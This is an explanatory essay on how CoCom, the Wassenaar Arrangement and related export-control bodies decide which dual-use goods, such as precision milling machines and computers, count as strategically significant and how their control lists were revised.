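# How multilateral export-control bodies assess the strategic significance of dual-use goods

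## What multilateral export-control bodies are and what they decide

Multilateral export-control bodies are groups of governments that agree on which goods, software and technical knowledge their companies may export only with official permission. The best known are the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom), through which the United States and its allies restricted sales to communist states from 1949 to 1994, and the Wassenaar Arrangement, which 33 states founded in 1996 and which now has 42 members. Both bodies have dealt with weapons, but CoCom's members argued mostly about civilian products that an army could also use, since nobody doubted that governments should supervise weapons sales.

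### The basic terms

Dual-use items are products, materials, software or know-how with both civilian and military uses. For example, a milling machine that moves its cutting tool along several axes at once can shape car engine parts and, if it is precise enough, submarine propellers. A better-shaped propeller makes a submarine quieter and harder to find.

A control list is the agreed list of items that exporters may not ship abroad without a licence, meaning the government's prior permission. Its entries describe items by technical properties rather than brand name. One entry on the American list of the 1980s, for example, covered devices that deliver electric pulses with a peak power above 20 megawatts or a duration under 0.1 microsecond. An entry for milling machines might specify a number of axes and a degree of accuracy. Such values are called control thresholds, and a machine outside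 the range they define needs no licence under that entry.

Strategic significance is the degree to which an item would strengthen a potential adversary's military capability. It is a matter of degree because an army can make some use of almost anything, including flour and lorries. The American export law of 1979 set the threshold at goods that would make "a significant contribution to the military potential" of another country, to the detriment of US security. The law also let the government restrict exports to relieve shortages at home or to further foreign policy, and the National Academies' *Finding Common Ground* (1991) treats the three grounds separately. A government that blocks a sale to protest against human rights abuses is not judging the military value of the goods.

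### Why governments controlled civilian technology

Before 1940 the US government had no legal means of stopping peacetime sales of militarily useful goods to likely enemies, so American firms could sell almost anything to Germany, Italy or Japan. Japan's arms industry seems to have gained a good deal from American technology, materials and capital, according to the National Academies' *The Dimensions of National Security Export Controls* (1987). Congress gave the president power over such exports for two years in 1940, then kept extending it. When Congress wrote a peacetime export-control law in 1949, the debates included reminders that goods sold to Japan had been "subsequently used against our own people". Shortages were still a large part of the case for controls.

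The more lasting reason came from military planning in NATO, the Western alliance founded in 1949. The Soviet Union and its allies had more soldiers and conventional weapons. Western governments judged that they could not match those numbers and, for political and economic reasons, should not try, so in the early 1950s they chose to rely on better equipment. Planners called this a "force multiplier" strategy because superior technology lets a smaller force do the work of a larger one.

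When security depends on a technological lead, a sale that narrows the lead does harm even if the item sold is not a weapon, which explains the interest in machine tools and computers. The National Academies describe the controls as an inevitable outgrowth of this strategy, meant to prevent or delay improvements in the opposing forces. Even a delay was useful to an alliance that expected to keep inventing.

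The strategy became more expensive over time, as each judgement that a product was strategically significant led to more lost business. During the détente of the late 1960s and the 1970s, civilian industry began to lead the military in many areas of advanced technology, and dual-use goods made up a growing part of world trade. The National Academies observe that controls which had once affected a few specialised products came to affect an increasing share of America's commercial exports.

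### CoCom

CoCom grew out of private talks between the United States, Britain and France after the Second World War. In 1948 the United States began to enlist other West European governments. The founders completed the framework in November 1949, and the committee started work on 1 January 1950. Its first members were the United States, Britain, France, Italy, the Netherlands, Belgium and Luxembourg. Norway, Denmark, Canada and West Germany joined within months, Portugal in 1952, and Japan, Greece and Turkey in 1953. Spain and Australia had also joined by 1991, making 17 members. Sweden and Switzerland, which made some of the same goods as the members, stayed outside to protect their neutrality but cooperated informally and somewhat unpredictably.

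The arrangement was not based on a treaty. The US Office of Technology Assessment's *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979), written for Congress, is the fullest early account. It states that the founders probably never put their understanding in writing and that it was most likely a "gentlemen's agreement". Members had no legal duty to take part or to follow a decision.

At first, American aid held CoCom together. In 1949 US aid to Western Europe came to almost $6.3 billion, while Western Europe's total trade with Eastern Europe was worth about $1.8 billion. The United States soon passed a law threatening to end aid to any country that shipped embargoed goods to the communist bloc, but never carried out the threat. Trade with the East overtook aid in 1955 and this leverage faded, yet the allies stayed. In the late 1970s, the Office of Technology Assessment interviewed officials and businessmen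 in West Germany, France and Japan, who complained at length about American delays but still mostly thought CoCom useful. The Office calls these interviews impressionistic, but they suggest that the lack of a treaty helped make membership bearable. German officials expected CoCom to collapse if parliaments had to ratify it, because governments would then have to defend the embargo in public.

The committee kept three lists:

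- a munitions list, for military items;
- an atomic energy list, for reactors, their components and sources of fissionable material;
- an industrial list, for dual-use items such as jet engines, air traffic control equipment and computers.

Most of CoCom's work and disputes concerned the industrial list, which had three grades in the 1970s. Members agreed not to sell items in the strictest grade to communist states unless the committee granted an exception. They could sell items in the middle grade up to a fixed quantity. They could sell items in the mildest grade freely, but the exporting government had to monitor how the buyer used the goods and report the sale to CoCom.

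CoCom made every decision unanimously, which in practice meant only that no member objected. The rule applied to the contents of its lists, individual sales and the choice of countries under embargo. CoCom could not legally bind its members, so outvoting them would have achieved little. The rule also gave every member a veto over its allies' trade. If a French company wanted to sell an embargoed machine to Poland, for example, the United States could block CoCom's approval by objecting.

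Only a member's own courts and officials could punish a company that broke the rules, and CoCom had no means of punishing a government. A member that failed to persuade the others could declare a "national interest exception" and export anyway. A State Department official put the number of such cases at about 12 in thirty years. That figure understates how often members avoided the committee's control, because governments more often kept difficult cases from it altogether, as Britain did when it first proposed selling Harrier jets to China.

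No one knows how often members cheated. American executives were sure their competitors did, mostly based on anecdotes, and governments treated proof of violations as highly sensitive. An illegal sale of high-precision milling machines by the companies Toshiba and Kongsberg later drew public attention to how committed each member was.

The end of the Cold War left CoCom without its original target. On 16 November 1993 its 17 members agreed in The Hague to dissolve it, and it ceased to exist on 31 March 1994. In *The Reincarnation of CoCom*, a study of the change from CoCom to Wassenaar, Lipson (1999) points to worries about national competitiveness, a fear that the controls were slowing market reform in former communist countries, and a feeling that the United States had dominated the committee. He also reports that accounts differ on who initiated the decision. American officials traced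 it to talks between Presidents Clinton and Yeltsin in April 1993, while one journalist credited a German demand.

### The Wassenaar Arrangement

The same governments wanted a successor to CoCom. After the Gulf War of 1991, they had discovered how far Iraq's weapons programmes had advanced, partly with goods bought abroad, and they took this as a warning about careless exports in general. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's account of its origins, they kept using the CoCom lists as a basis for national controls while they negotiated the successor, provisionally called the "New Forum".

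The negotiations took more than two years, and the hardest issue was Russia, which had contracts to sell submarines, tanks and fighter aircraft to Iran. The United States pressed at one stage to go ahead without the Russians, but European governments thought a body without them would be neither effective nor legitimate, and their view prevailed. Russia joined in September 1995, and the 33 founding members, several of them former targets of CoCom, reached final agreement in July 1996.

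The Wassenaar Arrangement's founding document, the *Initial Elements* (1996), gives the arrangement's purpose as preventing "destabilising accumulations" of weapons and of the dual-use goods that support them, and states that it "will not be directed against any state or group of states". This makes strategic significance harder to assess than it was under CoCom, whose members could ask how much a machine would help the Soviet armed forces. Wassenaar's members have to judge a machine's military value without an agreed adversary, and they include Russia and Ukraine, which are at war with each other.

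The new body, the Wassenaar Arrangement, resembles the old one in legal form. It has no treaty, and its secretariat says members take decisions "on a politically binding basis", so a government that ignores a decision faces displeasure but not legal action. All decisions require consensus. The members keep a munitions list of 22 categories and a dual-use list of more than 1,000 items, ranging from special materials through electronics and computers to aerospace. Each state implements the lists through its own laws.

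CoCom and the Wassenaar Arrangement differ mainly in who decides on a sale. CoCom's members had to give unanimous approval for any sale of an embargoed item to the Soviet bloc. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement, the decision is "the sole responsibility of each Participating State", and one government's refusal does not oblige the others to refuse. If Germany denies a licence for a milling machine, Italy may still license the same machine for the same customer.

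A member that approves the sale of an item classed as sensitive must tell the other members within 60 days, and preferably within 30, if another member refused an essentially identical transaction in the previous three years. Export-control officials call such a sale an undercut. Lipson argues that the notice helps only if governments use it to talk before the deal is done, which the rule does not require. He also cites a report that Russia had wanted to use other countries' refusals as sales leads for its own exporters. Critics at the time thought the design was a poor replacement for CoCom, while American officials defended it as a foundation to build on.

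A Wassenaar member cannot veto another member's sale, but it can still veto changes to the common control list. A European Commission white paper of January 2024 mentioned reports that Russia had blocked controls on emerging technologies in this way, according to the National Law Review's *EU export control list update* (2026). The deliberations are confidential, so outsiders cannot check who blocked which proposals. However, the European Commission (2025) itself stated that Russia's behaviour after its attack on Ukraine had limited the number of list changes the export-control bodies adopted in 2024.

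European Union states have since added entries, including some for advanced chips, based on commitments they accepted outside the consensus. The Wassenaar process still continues. In December 2025, the chair of its annual meeting announced updated entries for lasers and imaging sensors, and the removal of some temperature sensors and underwater vision systems "now deemed to have no military significance" (Wassenaar Arrangement, *Statement Issued by the Plenary Chair on 2025 Outcomes*, 2025).

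Three other bodies work in a similar way on exports relevant to weapons of mass destruction. The Nuclear Suppliers Group, dating from 1975 according to SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, covers nuclear equipment, materials and technology. The Missile Technology Control Regime of 1987 covers missiles and uncrewed aircraft that can deliver such weapons, and related dual-use items. The Australia Group (2025), founded in 1985, harmonises its members' controls on exports that could contribute to chemical and biological weapons.

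### Two separate decisions

Governments make two decisions about a product like the milling machine. The first is whether machines of that type belong on the control list. Officials consider what such a machine could do for an army, regardless of who might buy it. They have to define the controlled machines in technical terms that a customs officer can apply and that exclude ordinary workshop machines. The decision then applies to every exporter in every member state until the members change it.

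The other decision is whether to license a particular sale. Suppose the machine is on the list and a foreign car maker orders one. A licensing officer must consider the destination country and the security situation around it, how sensitive the machine is, whether the buyer is what it claims to be, and how it says it will use the machine. The officer may approve the same model for one factory and refuse it for another. Listing a machine therefore does not in itself ban its export. Even CoCom, whose strictest grade was nominally an embargo, approved the vast majority of the exceptions its members requested.

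CoCom's members jointly decided which goods to list and whether to license their export. They also agreed on which countries to treat as adversaries and could vary the technical limits by country. From 1985, they applied looser limits to China than to the Soviet Union. Wassenaar's members jointly decide only what to list. The European Union works in much the same way, with one list for all its members and national authorities that grant the licences.

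Errors in the two decisions also have different consequences. An officer who licenses the wrong buyer has at least seen the application and can refuse the next one. If the members leave a dangerous type of machine off the list, exporters ordinarily have no reason to apply, and the machines can leave the country without any official checking the buyer.

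## The criteria for calling a civilian product strategically significant

To get milling machines onto CoCom's industrial list, a government had to show that they met at least one of three written criteria. As the National Academies reported in 1987, the list covered:

- items designed specially for arms or military systems, or used principally to develop, produce or operate them;
- items containing unique technological know-how that might give "significant direct assistance" to a target country's arms production;
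- items in which the target countries had a deficiency that held back their arms production, and which they were unlikely to overcome "within a reasonable period".

The arms-use criterion is the narrowest. It covers a lathe built to bore gun barrels, even if a civilian factory could use it for something else. The words "used principally" are harder to apply. Banks and airlines might buy most of the world's fast computers while weapons laboratories buy most of those that reach one country, and the criterion does not specify whether worldwide use or use in that country counts.

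The know-how criterion covers items from which a buyer would learn something, such as a jet engine sold with detailed maintenance instructions. The word "unique" in the criterion, if read strictly, would exclude anything that two companies had developed independently. The word "might" broadens the criterion, because an official who wants to list an item need only show that it could help the buyer.

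To apply the deficiency criterion, officials need to know what the target country's factories can make and how fast those factories are improving, which they cannot learn by examining the item. An unaltered machine may therefore be significant in one decade but not in the next. CoCom's text gives no figure for a "reasonable period", so members could take it to mean two years or ten. The criterion could also cover ordinary goods. For example, a civilian telephone exchange arguably qualifies if bad telephone lines slow down the ministry that runs the arms factories.

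### Four routes from a civilian item to military strength

CoCom's criteria describe types of item. In 1991 the National Academies instead listed four ways trade in dual-use items can benefit an adversary's forces.

The first route is immediate insertion into existing military systems, as when engineers replace an unreliable chip in a military system with a better Western one. The second is insertion into future systems. A designer might build a new sonar around a Western array processor, a device that performs many calculations at once. The third route, short-term enabling, covers items that stay in the factory and improve its products. The Academies' example is high-performance machine tools that can make better fire-control systems for tanks or quieter submarine propellers. The fourth, long-term enabling, strengthens the country's high-technology industry in general. The examples are large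 numbers of mid-range engineering workstations, and joint ventures in which many Soviet citizens learn to manage manufacturing and research.

Immediate insertion may have been the least important route. The Academies note that, according to intelligence evidence, the Soviet Union rarely put Western hardware directly into the systems it fielded. If that is right, the case for controlling dual-use items rested mostly on how they helped Soviet factories and designers.

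Long-term enabling is too broad a criterion because it does not specify how large a product's contribution must be or how soon it must arrive. A workstation helps engineers design better products, which strengthen industry, which eventually builds better weapons. Each step is plausible, but the same reasoning applies to photocopiers, management courses and reliable electricity. The Academies themselves say that this criterion includes "almost any item" that could speed up the development of Soviet high-technology industry.

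American procedure made this worse because defence and intelligence officials faced no real limit on the number of items they could propose and did not have to reveal which ones they cared about most. The Academies concluded that these officials had an incentive to list everything that might conceivably be useful to the target countries.

The proposed remedy began with a presidential directive stating which objectives the controls should serve and how much each mattered. Officials would then divide broad classes of goods into smaller groups that they could rank. "Computers", for example, included both workstations and supercomputers, which posed quite different security risks when sold. A rule that controlled all computers above a certain capability did not let senior decision makers see how much more the military worried about supercomputers.

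### From controlling products to controlling know-how

The American interest in enabling, as opposed to insertion, dates largely from the 1970s. Before 1970 the US government banned nearly all exports to the Soviet Union. It therefore had little need to decide which technologies were most important, as Finkler, Boezer and colleagues point out in *Technology Transfer in a Changing National Security Environment* (1990), a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses. Détente made that decision necessary, and the Pentagon assigned the question to a task force under J. Fred Bucy, an executive at the chip maker Texas Instruments. The task force produced the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), usually called the Bucy report.

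Bucy's task force set up four groups of industry executives and officials to study airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices such as chips. All four concluded that design and manufacturing know-how mattered far more than finished products. A country that learns to make computers, instead of just buying one, can build as many as it likes and improve the design. The exporting government also cannot take back what foreign engineers have learned.

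The groups ranked 17 ways of transferring technology by their effectiveness. Turnkey factories, which the seller builds and hands over ready to run, ranked highest, followed by licences that come with extensive teaching. Sales of products without maintenance and operating data ranked near the bottom, just above undocumented proposals, commercial literature and trade exhibits. The groups thought taking a product apart seldom revealed how its maker currently produced it.

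This ranking is expert opinion, and the report itself calls it "obviously arbitrary". Many of the experts worked for companies that would have gained from freer product sales. However, the groups reached similar rankings separately, and some of the same companies would have lost business under tight control of know-how.

The task force made an exception for what it called keystone equipment, meaning a machine that completes a production line and allows the factory to use the line fully. If a plant needs twenty machines to make a missile part and nineteen are general-purpose models, the twentieth is the one worth controlling. According to the report, computer-controlled production, inspection and test equipment is often keystone equipment.

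To pick out the exports that deserved close attention, the task force suggested five questions:

- Does the product have a significant military use in itself, judged by its performance?
- Does it provide a critical manufacturing capability for strategic products?
- Does the seller take active steps to transfer technology?
- Does the technology arrive in a form useful for design or manufacturing?
- Is the technology changing quickly?

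The task force expected most commercial product sales to raise few concerns on these questions and wanted officials to approve them quickly. It accepted that some undesirable technology would be exported as a result.

The report also partly defined CoCom's idea of a deficiency that a country cannot soon overcome. The task force recommended that officials compare the American position with the receiving country's current manufacturing practice and rate of progress. If both countries are improving the same technology in small steps, the gap will narrow whatever governments do, and controls can only delay this for a limited time. If the United States has made a conceptual jump, it should withhold the key elements of that jump. The task force did not say how many years of delay would make a control worthwhile.

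Congress wrote much of this thinking into the export law of 1979, which made the secretary of defense responsible for a Militarily Critical Technologies List. As Finkler and colleagues describe it, the list was to emphasise know-how, keystone equipment and goods that come with sophisticated operating or maintenance knowledge. By 1989 a technology could enter only if the target countries lacked access to it and it met at least one of three conditions:

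- an American military system used it, or soon would, and would perform severely worse in a primary mission without it;
- intelligence agencies expected the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, to try to acquire it;
- it was a leading-edge technology with high potential for advanced military applications.

The conditions are looser than Finkler and colleagues imply when they say that this process separated militarily critical technologies from merely useful ones. The Warsaw Pact could have wanted many things, and "high potential" is a forecast. The list also had a category for products of "intrinsic military utility", which included products that might strengthen an adversary just because of the quantity sold. In 1987 the National Academies described it as a list of technologies that the Pentagon considered to have present or future utility in military systems, which is a much weaker standard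 than "critical".

The list was a source of proposals for the American and CoCom control lists and a reference for officials who examined licence applications, but it did not control anything by itself.

Know-how is also hard to control. According to the Defense Science Board, some CoCom countries had the legal power to restrict products but not technical data, and in 1991 the National Academies listed many kinds of technical know-how as things governments could not control. The Bucy report partly avoids this problem by focusing mainly on active transfers, such as factory projects. These involve frequent contact between seller and buyer, normally over several years, so officials are more likely to notice them than a conversation at a conference.

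### The Wassenaar criteria

The governments negotiating CoCom's successor adopted new selection criteria in 1994 and amended them in 2004 and 2005. According to the Wassenaar Arrangement's *Compendium of Best Practice Documents* (2018), members should control dual-use items that are "major or key elements" in the indigenous development, production, use or enhancement of military capabilities. A footnote ties "military capabilities" to the Munitions List, so officials must connect the civilian item to a listed weapon or piece of military equipment. Another defines "use" to include maintenance, repair and refurbishment.

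The members should also evaluate each item against four further considerations:

- foreign availability outside the participating states;
- the ability to control exports of the item effectively;
- the ability to specify the item clearly and objectively;
- whether another export-control body already controls it, in which case Wassenaar should normally leave it alone.

CoCom's deficiency criterion is gone, since the members have no agreed adversary whose industrial weaknesses they could study. The text does not weight the four considerations or set thresholds for them, so two governments can apply it honestly to the same item and disagree. The text is still in use, and the Wassenaar secretariat posts it on its *Control Lists* page, next to the lists that members amended in December 2025.

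Foreign availability and controllability indicate whether a control would be effective, while the other tests measure military value. If a buyer can order an equally good machine from a country outside the export-control system, refusing the export mainly costs the exporter a sale.

The National Academies treat foreign availability as one part of controllability. Export controllability, one of the two kinds they distinguish, is the feasibility of keeping an item out of the target country. It requires a modest number of suppliers and users, all of whom governments can supervise, and items that officials can trace individually or that smugglers cannot easily hide. Foreign availability concerns only the suppliers, so a product that only member countries make may still be uncontrollable if millions of people own one.

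The Academies' main example is the personal computer, which had become a commodity. They use that term for a product that has large sales and many civilian uses, is stocked by many shops, and is priced so that the general public can afford it. For computing devices, their specialist panel suggested defining "large" sales as at least a million units produced worldwide.

End-use controllability is how feasible it is to keep an item in civilian hands and in civilian use after delivery. It depends on few users, a site with limited access, and an operator with the authority, means and will to keep others out. A large computer in a guarded hall might meet these conditions, but a box of chips would not.

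In June 1990 CoCom replaced its standard of "strategic significance" with "strategic criticality". It did not define the new term, except to say that members would consider how controllable an item was. In *Controls Still Needed on High Technology Exports to the U.S.S.R*, a paper for the Heritage Foundation, a conservative research institute, McLaughlin (1990) objected that members could now free an item from controls merely because it was difficult to control, even if it was useful to the Soviet military.

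The National Academies partly concede this point, acknowledging that even a very leaky system would probably impede some acquisitions. They reply that governments were not trying to block every acquisition regardless of the consequences, and had to weigh a small delay against the economic and diplomatic harm of imposing it. That seems right for the decision to list an item, but it is a reason to record whether an item is dangerous separately from whether it can be controlled. An item that is dangerous and uncontrollable calls for some other response, and a government that has marked it "not critical" may not look for one.

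Wassenaar's members also pick out two narrower groups of items. The Sensitive List is a subset of the dual-use list, and the Very Sensitive List is a subset of the Sensitive List. The tests get stricter mainly through changes of adjective:

| List | Part the item plays | Capability it supports |
|---|---|---|
| Dual-use list as a whole | "Major or key" element | Military capabilities covered by the Munitions List |
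| Sensitive List | Key element "directly related" to the capability | Advanced conventional military capabilities |
| Very Sensitive List | Key element "essential" for the capability | The most advanced conventional military capabilities |

For both narrower lists, the spread of the capability must also "significantly undermine" the arrangement's objectives. The Sensitive List should leave out materials and components in general commercial use. Members set the technical thresholds case by case. A US Commerce Department guide, *The Wassenaar Arrangement List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies*, calls Sensitive List items "militarily critical", the phrase Congress used in 1979. Under a footnote to each test, states may treat other controlled items with the same care in special circumstances.

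The classification affects how governments license exports. Under the Wassenaar Arrangement's non-binding guidelines, governments may cover items on the basic and Sensitive lists with general licences, but should license Very Sensitive items case by case. A general licence permits a whole range of sales in advance.

### A precision machine tool under both sets of criteria

A car maker might order a computer-controlled milling machine that is accurate to a few microns (thousandths of a millimetre) and could also shape submarine propellers.

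The machine would probably not be controlled under CoCom's arms-use criterion, since its maker designed it for general industry and most of its buyers are civilian. The know-how criterion gives no clear result. The machine could certainly assist arms production directly, but whether its technology is "unique" depends on how many companies can build one. The outcome therefore depends on the deficiency criterion. The machine qualifies if Soviet factories need it to make quieter submarines and are years away from building one as accurate, but not if they are about to produce their own.

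Officials using the Defense Science Board's approach would reach a similar answer by different reasoning. They would ask whether a propeller plant could get everything else it needed. If so, the milling machine would be the keystone. They would give little weight to the car maker's promise to use the machine only for engines, because the task force held that such statements cannot prevent the military use of equipment that is inherently able to make strategic products.

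Under the Wassenaar criteria, officials would start with the Munitions List. Submarines are weapons of war, so a machine that makes an important part of them can count as a key element in their production. Next come the practical considerations:

- On foreign availability, the answer depends on who has joined. Comparable machines from neutral Switzerland could weaken the case for a CoCom control. Switzerland now belongs to the Wassenaar Arrangement, and only machines from non-members such as China count.
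- The export of such machines is fairly controllable. They are large and expensive, and few companies make the best ones. Toshiba's illegal sale shows that this is no guarantee.
- Officials can specify the machine by its axes and accuracy. The Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) has a whole category for "Materials Processing".
- If the Nuclear Suppliers Group already controls the machine, Wassenaar's members need an additional reason to list it.

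There is therefore a good case for putting the machine on the dual-use list. The case for the Sensitive List is weaker, because officials would have to argue that a general-purpose tool is "directly related" to an advanced capability. To put it on the Very Sensitive List, they would have to show that it is essential to the most advanced submarines.

Neither set of criteria determines how accurate a machine tool must be before it is controlled. Before 1990, according to McLaughlin, the limit for sales to the Soviet Union was an accuracy of around 10 microns. The United States then proposed to free machines accurate to 2 or 3 microns, and in June 1990 CoCom agreed to ease its controls along those lines. A machine accurate to 5 microns that was barred from sale in the spring could therefore be sold by the summer. It could still cut the same propellers, but governments had changed their minds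 about the danger from the Soviet Union and what they lost by withholding the machine.

### How broadly to read the criteria

McLaughlin argues for a broad reading of strategic significance because modern armed forces depend on many industrial products. He says controls on computers, machine tools and electronics protect American security even when the product is not a weapon. Even fairly simple machine tools could make engine parts and chassis for tanks. In 1990 the Soviet Union still had about 50,000 tanks and 4.5 million troops, and he expected its generals to compensate for shrinking forces with better technology. The Heritage Foundation's earlier paper *A Need for Tighter Controls on High Tech Exports* claimed that the Soviet military took half as long as the United States to turn a newly acquired technology into a fielded weapon. If so, even a short lapse in control could seriously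 harm American security.

McLaughlin also thought that caution restricted little trade. Only 6 per cent of the value of American exports to the Soviet bloc had been subject to bans since 1987, and about 85 per cent of exports to the Soviet Union were farm products that needed no licence. He argued that if spies obtained everything anyway, as some claimed, Soviet weapons would be as good as American ones. The Pentagon's comparison put the United States ahead in 15 of 32 categories of deployed weapons.

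These figures are weaker evidence than he suggests. A lead in 15 categories is not evidence that export controls produced it, and four decades of controls had not secured a lead in the other 17. The trade figures cover only sales to the East, but American controls also applied to many friendly countries because officials feared that buyers there would pass goods on. *Export Controls Industrial Policy in Reverse* cites a 1987 estimate by the National Academy of Sciences that the system cost US exporters $9.3 billion a year.

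Canada, Britain, France, West Germany and Japan wanted a narrower reading of the criteria. According to a 1987 National Academies report, these governments had argued for years that CoCom's list was too long, and that it would be more credible and easier to enforce without widely available items. The Bucy task force had also wanted a drastically shorter list, because American officials were receiving more than 200 licence applications a day and seemed to give routine product sales as much attention as transfers of know-how.

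The National Academies added that the West's lead depended on continued innovation, open exchange among scientists and healthy economies, all of which broad controls could damage. According to the Los Angeles Times' *High-Tech Sale Curbs Found to Sap Jobs, Funds*, a draft of their study stated that stringent controls could benefit US security only in the "shrinking number of cases" where America alone had the technology.

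McLaughlin replied that the allies mainly wanted export markets for their own industries. That may well be true, but it does not show that they were wrong about which items were widely available. A stronger reply is that the narrow reading judges items one at a time. Ten thousand workstations, along with the training to use them, may do a great deal for an arms industry even if a single workstation does little. Officials will miss that effect with any criterion they apply to individual products.

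The National Academies recognised that quantity matters, which is why their account of long-term enabling refers to "large numbers" of workstations. But quantity is a reason to watch or limit the volume of sales, and it does not justify placing every useful product under the same restrictions. The narrow reading is a better basis for choosing items for a control list, because the broad one gives officials no reason to leave anything out.

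## How items are put on the control list and taken off it

Governments' criteria affect exporters only once the members of a control body agree on the wording of a list entry. CoCom's members did most of this work in list reviews, where they could add entries, delete them or change their technical limits. They held reviews in 1954, 1958, 1961, 1964, 1967, 1971 and 1974–75. Another was under way in 1979, when the US Office of Technology Assessment described the procedure to Congress.

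### A proposal in the 1979 review

According to *Multilateral Export Control Policy*, a member that wanted to remove an item from the control list had to submit its proposal at least four months before the review opened. Any other member could answer with a counterproposal, preferably 45 to 60 days before the opening. For example, if Britain had proposed removing milling machines of moderate accuracy, the United States might have offered to remove only those with three axes or fewer.

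The members completed the review in two rounds. The first produced a draft of the changes they had agreed on. If all members accepted the draft, the revised list took effect 60 days later. At this stage, a government could still reject the draft by itself, but it needed the support of a second country to propose changing an entry. Members could also propose changes for consistency, such as giving milling machines and lathes the same definition of accuracy.

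Raanan (1991), in *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a legal study of CoCom, describes a special rule for older products. If Western companies had used an item commercially for at least five years, the committee treated a proposal to take it off the list as approved unless a member submitted a counterproposal. A single counterproposal brought the item back under the ordinary rule of unanimity, so a government that wanted to keep the control had to submit one but did not have to persuade any other member.

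In Washington, the State Department had the main responsibility for the American proposals. Technical Task Groups, with members from several departments, evaluated every item that the review would consider. They looked at:

- a description of the item in layman's terms;
- how far the United States, other CoCom members, neutral countries and communist countries could make it or obtain it;
- its civilian and military uses, and how significant they were;
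- whether governments could control it in practice, and how easily a buyer could use something else instead;
- how technical progress was changing its use, and how quickly;
- existing controls on its design and manufacture;
- whether a buyer could learn the technology by taking the product apart, and what the result would be good for;
- any critical technologies or keystone equipment involved.

About half of these factors concern whether a control would work or how long it would stay useful, rather than the item's military usefulness. A task group might find that Soviet submarine yards badly needed a milling machine and also that Swedish companies sold a similar one. The Office of Technology Assessment mentions no rule for weighing one finding against the other.

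It does mention that the review machinery tended to disappear after each review, so the government had to rebuild it for the next one. This sometimes caused long delays before the United States had a position to present.

### The length of the list

CoCom never published its list, but outsiders could work out most of it. The published American list distinguished the items that the United States controlled alone from those it controlled jointly with its allies, and the joint items were in effect the CoCom list. The researchers Richard Cupitt and John McIntyre used national lists and private interviews to estimate the number of entries over time:

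| Date | Entries on the embargo list | Change from the row above |
|---|---|---|
| November 1949 | 86 | – |
| November 1951 | 270 | +184 |
| January 1952 | 285 | +15 |
| March 1954 | 265 | −20 |
| August 1954 | 170 | −95 |
| March 1958 | 181 | +11 |
| July 1958 | 118 | −63 |
| August 1965 | 161 | +43 |
| September 1972 | 151 | −10 |
| March 1976 | 149 | −2 |

The list more than tripled around the start of the Korean War. The 1954 and 1958 reviews each removed over a third of it within a few months. *Multilateral Export Control Policy* attributes the changes partly to East-West relations and partly to European members, who wanted as few goods as possible classed as strategic so that they could trade more. From the mid-1960s the number of items hardly changed. In a 1978 statement, the American government explained that members had already considered the same items many times, so most changes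 only updated technical descriptions.

The number of entries is a poor measure of how strict the controls were. One entry may cover a single exotic alloy, while another covers every computer above a certain speed. If members double the permitted speed, they may remove thousands of products from control without deleting an entry. Raanan cites a 1990 press report that put the number of controlled products at 130,000 to 140,000, when the list had only 116 entries.

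The procedure changed in the 1980s. After the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan, the Reagan administration persuaded its allies to hold CoCom's first ministerial meeting in 25 years, in January 1982, and the ministers ordered a comprehensive review. According to the National Academies' *An Assessment of the Multilateral Export Control System*, by the time the review ended in 1985 the members had added certain machine tools, dry docks, chipmaking equipment, robotics and software. They had also removed controls on lower-level computers, which settled a ten-year dispute. Raanan gives a total of 124 entries for 1985, fewer than in 1976, although the member governments were trying to tighten the embargo.

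In 1985 the members also replaced the occasional general review with a continuous one that covered about a quarter of the list each year, on a four-year cycle. This gave governments a reason to keep their review staff in place. However, an entry that became obsolete just after its review could wait almost four years for the next one, a long delay for fast-changing goods such as computers.

### Why obsolete items stayed on the list

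Additions and removals both required unanimity, so a single government's objection could keep a new item off the list or a listed item on it. The National Academies thought unanimity was essential for additions, since every member had to believe in a control it would then have to enforce, but called it "an unnecessary obstacle" for removals.

If 15 of 16 members conclude that a ten-year-old computer model is on sale all over Asia and no longer worth controlling, but the sixteenth objects, the other 15 must still refuse to sell it. The National Academies expected governments in this position to support the control officially but enforce it laxly. This could weaken other controls too, because an exporter who sees officials ignore one entry has less reason to take the others seriously.

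The objector was usually the United States, which typically asked for more extensive controls at reviews than its partners did. It also had a much larger export-control bureaucracy and submitted more proposals. Most other members put less effort into deciding what to control and reacted to American proposals, often under pressure from their own exporters. American officials could easily dismiss an argument for deletion as commercially motivated when it came from a government with few studies of its own.

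The National Academies proposed several remedies:

- Members should be able to remove an item with less than unanimous agreement.
- A "sunset" clause should remove some items automatically at the next regular review unless members justified them again and agreed to keep them. This might apply only to the items covered by CoCom's administrative exception notes.
- The review cycle should be shorter, for example two years, which would probably require a shorter list.
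- Canada, Britain, France, Japan and West Germany should assess items as thoroughly as the United States did, so that proposals for removal would come with proper evidence.

If a majority could have removed items from the list, the United States could still have restricted them after being outvoted. It already kept its own controls on items that its allies sold freely, and restricted the re-export of American components from allied countries. The sunset clause would have transferred the veto to opponents of a control. Any single government could have freed an item by declining to renew the control, so supporters would have had to make their case again at each review.

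Even without these reforms, members lifted controls on some slower personal computers at a meeting in January 1988 because these had become widely available, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Allies to Tighten Export Controls*. The United States had called the meeting to demand stricter enforcement after Toshiba's illegal sale of milling machines, so it was evidently willing to drop controls on items of little strategic value. Members made much larger cuts two years later, when the American government itself decided that the list was too long.

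### The core list of 1991

The members began a major review in January 1990, two months after the opening of the Berlin Wall. In June they agreed to remove 30 of the 116 entries and planned to remove eight more, which would leave 78. They also decided to replace the industrial list with a shorter "core list". Governments had until 15 October to submit proposals. The American proposal, as Raanan describes it, had eight groups: electronics, materials, telecommunications, sensors and lasers, navigation and avionics, marine technology, computers, and aerospace and propulsion.

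CoCom members reached agreement in Paris on 23 May 1991 and planned to apply the new list from 1 September. *Statement by Press Secretary Fitzwater on Multilateral Export Controls* (Fitzwater, 1991) announced a 50 per cent reduction on top of the 33 per cent agreed in June 1990, which together would leave about a third of the earlier controls. It attributed the reduction to the changed strategic situation and the rapid spread of some technologies. The remaining items were supposed to be those that preserved the West's lead in weapons, which the Gulf War had just shown to be valuable. Most computers that American companies exported no longer needed CoCom controls.

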